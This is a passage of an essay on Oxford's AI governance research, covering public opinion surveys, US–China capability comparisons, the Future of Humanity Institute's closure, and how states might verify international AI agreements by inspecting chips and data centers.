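Dafoe wanted to study public opinion because it can start a race that a government doesn't want. For example, American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the satellite Sputnik went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade people that the launch mattered little. But within months the public reaction had changed American technology policy.

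Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for "Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends" (2019). They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. About half trusted university researchers to develop it and about half trusted the military, the highest levels of trust for any group. Although 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management, that statement is hard to disagree with, so we learn little from their agreement about which rules people would accept. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of machines doing most economically important work better than people by 2028. AI researchers were more cautious in a survey led by Katja Grace. The median researcher gave about a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe warns against relying on these figures, since being good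 at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study, "Deciphering China's AI Dream", compared China and the United States on hardware, data, research and the commercial AI industry. It combined the results into an index on which China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data. Ding also argued that Chinese AI policy was less centrally directed than many Americans assumed, because companies and local governments did much of the work. Sandberg credits him with debunking several misconceptions about the competition. The index depends on which measures it includes and how they are weighted, and it is now old. DeepSeek nearly matched an OpenAI model in January 2025, which suggests a much narrower gap. Such comparisons matter because, in the race model, a government that wrongly believes its rival is just behind will cut safety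 unnecessarily.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 others, came out of a workshop that FHI organised. It forecasts the following five years and reports no measurements. It predicts that AI will make existing attacks cheaper, make new kinds possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. It illustrates this with invented cases, such as a cleaning robot that slips in among a ministry's own robots and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. This concern is close to Bostrom's fear of what individuals might do. But the paper proposes remedies for the people who make AI to adopt, such as assessing the risks of research before publishing it and borrowing practices from computer security.

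In "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?" (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp took up the singleton question on a smaller scale, where there were real cases to compare. They used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to consider whether AI needs one main international body or can manage with many overlapping ones. A single body has more authority, and small countries can take part more easily when there is only one meeting to attend. But it is also slow, it can fail all at once, and it may have to choose between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for everybody. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. For the time being, they advised watching how the existing patchwork of institutions performed.

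Other work also made the philosophers' ideas more specific. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out how a company might legally bind itself to a windfall clause, one way of honouring Bostrom's common good principle. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch plan and found that radical proposals for international control can attract wide support, though it may be shallow.

### How the institute closed

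Sandberg writes that the governance programme left the university in 2021 to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. The programme, GovAI, is now an independent organisation led by Ben Garfinkel, and its annual report for 2025 describes plans for a larger presence in Washington.

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. FHI had enough money at the time. In 2018 it had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, and it never managed to spend a large part of it. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. FHI could not replace the junior researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

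Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the institute's closing statement, which described its difficulties with the faculty as "increasing administrative headwinds". Both that statement and Sandberg's history give the institute's side, and the faculty may have had good reasons for wanting slow and careful hiring. Bostrom's old racist email became public only in January 2023, so it can't have caused the freeze, though it is unlikely to have made the faculty more willing to renew contracts. The statement also says that subjects which once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" now have homes in AI companies, governments and other research centres, which was already largely true of AI governance three years before the institute closed.

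The new field kept the philosophers' interest in races and coordination, along with their point that promises are hard to rely on if nobody can check them. It mostly stopped trying to explain or evaluate a world government. Some people, such as Assadi, still consider one, but only as one of several ways to restrain competition.

### Watching chips instead of people

Oxford's recent work on checking whether promises are kept comes mainly from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two of the people Dafoe thanks in his agenda, Brundage and the political scientist Robert Trager, later helped write the initiative's main report on the subject.

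Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask how states could tell whether others were keeping an agreement about AI. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centers, algorithms improve fast, armies and spies use AI, and treaties may have to cover even secret uses. On those assumptions, they conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal. States couldn't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI in weapons, they rate the prospects "very limited" now and only "limited" after those five years.

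Their approach relies on chips because they are far easier to count and inspect than data or algorithms. States would use satellite pictures and intelligence to estimate each other's computing power. They would install special-purpose hardware in data centers to record what the chips did, and analyze sensitive records in a data center that both sides had inspected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the aim as showing that an actor follows the rules while protecting each side's most important secrets.

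| | High-tech Panopticon | Verification of rules on AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Everybody | Governments and companies with many AI chips |
| By whom | The authorities | Other parties to the agreement |
| By what means | Wearable cameras, software, officers | Satellites, intelligence, inspectors, hardware beside the chips |
| What could go unseen | Preparations that look innocent | Hidden chips, AI in weapons, new algorithms |

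Mutual inspection is much nearer to David Brin's reciprocal transparency than to the Panopticon. Wei Dai had objected that whoever pays for the cameras has no reason to share the pictures. That objection is weaker between two great powers, because neither will admit the other's inspectors unless it can send its own. A small country without chips or satellites would still have to trust what the inspectors reported.

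Inspections are weakest against undeclared data centers. Suppose inspectors check a random 5% of the computation at a declared data center, and a forbidden training run needs a hundred separate blocks of computation. The chance that they miss all hundred is about 0.6%. But if the run takes place in a data center they don't know about, checking the declared one more thoroughly won't help.

Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for a hundred days, a state that has hidden 10,000 would need a thousand days, which is long enough for somebody to notice the electricity use or for an employee to talk. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same run takes a hundred days again. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026, starts from this problem and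 argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips. A handful of people can work on algorithms, so checking on them would mean watching researchers, an option Bostrom had listed in *Superintelligence*. Even 100,000 researchers would be only about one person in 80,000 worldwide, but verification would again involve monitoring people.

An agreement's usefulness also depends on which danger it addresses. Data center inspections could slow a race between governments, which is the danger the race model describes. They would do almost nothing to stop one person with a dangerous germ, the case for which Bostrom thought universal surveillance might be necessary. The Oxford work on verification therefore offers a less frightening answer to only half of the problem described in the vulnerable world paper.

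Inspectors can make cheating more likely to be detected, but other states have to punish a state that cheats before it becomes too strong to penalise. Dafoe's condition about time to react is probably the hardest to meet if AI research itself is speeding up.

Others are more hopeful about the technology, or at least about ways around its limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal tools don't exist, but think physical inspections could often replace them if governments wanted an agreement badly enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

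Secrecy of that kind could also keep rivals from learning each other's capabilities, knowledge that put fierce rivals in more danger in the race model. An inspector who learns that the other side is a month behind could make matters worse if the treaty later collapses. It would be safer to learn only whether a rule had been kept, though a government will find it hard to trust a machine's report that it was when it can't see the evidence.

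Governments do not need any of this yet. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" that the two countries would hold regular talks. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits what either country may build.
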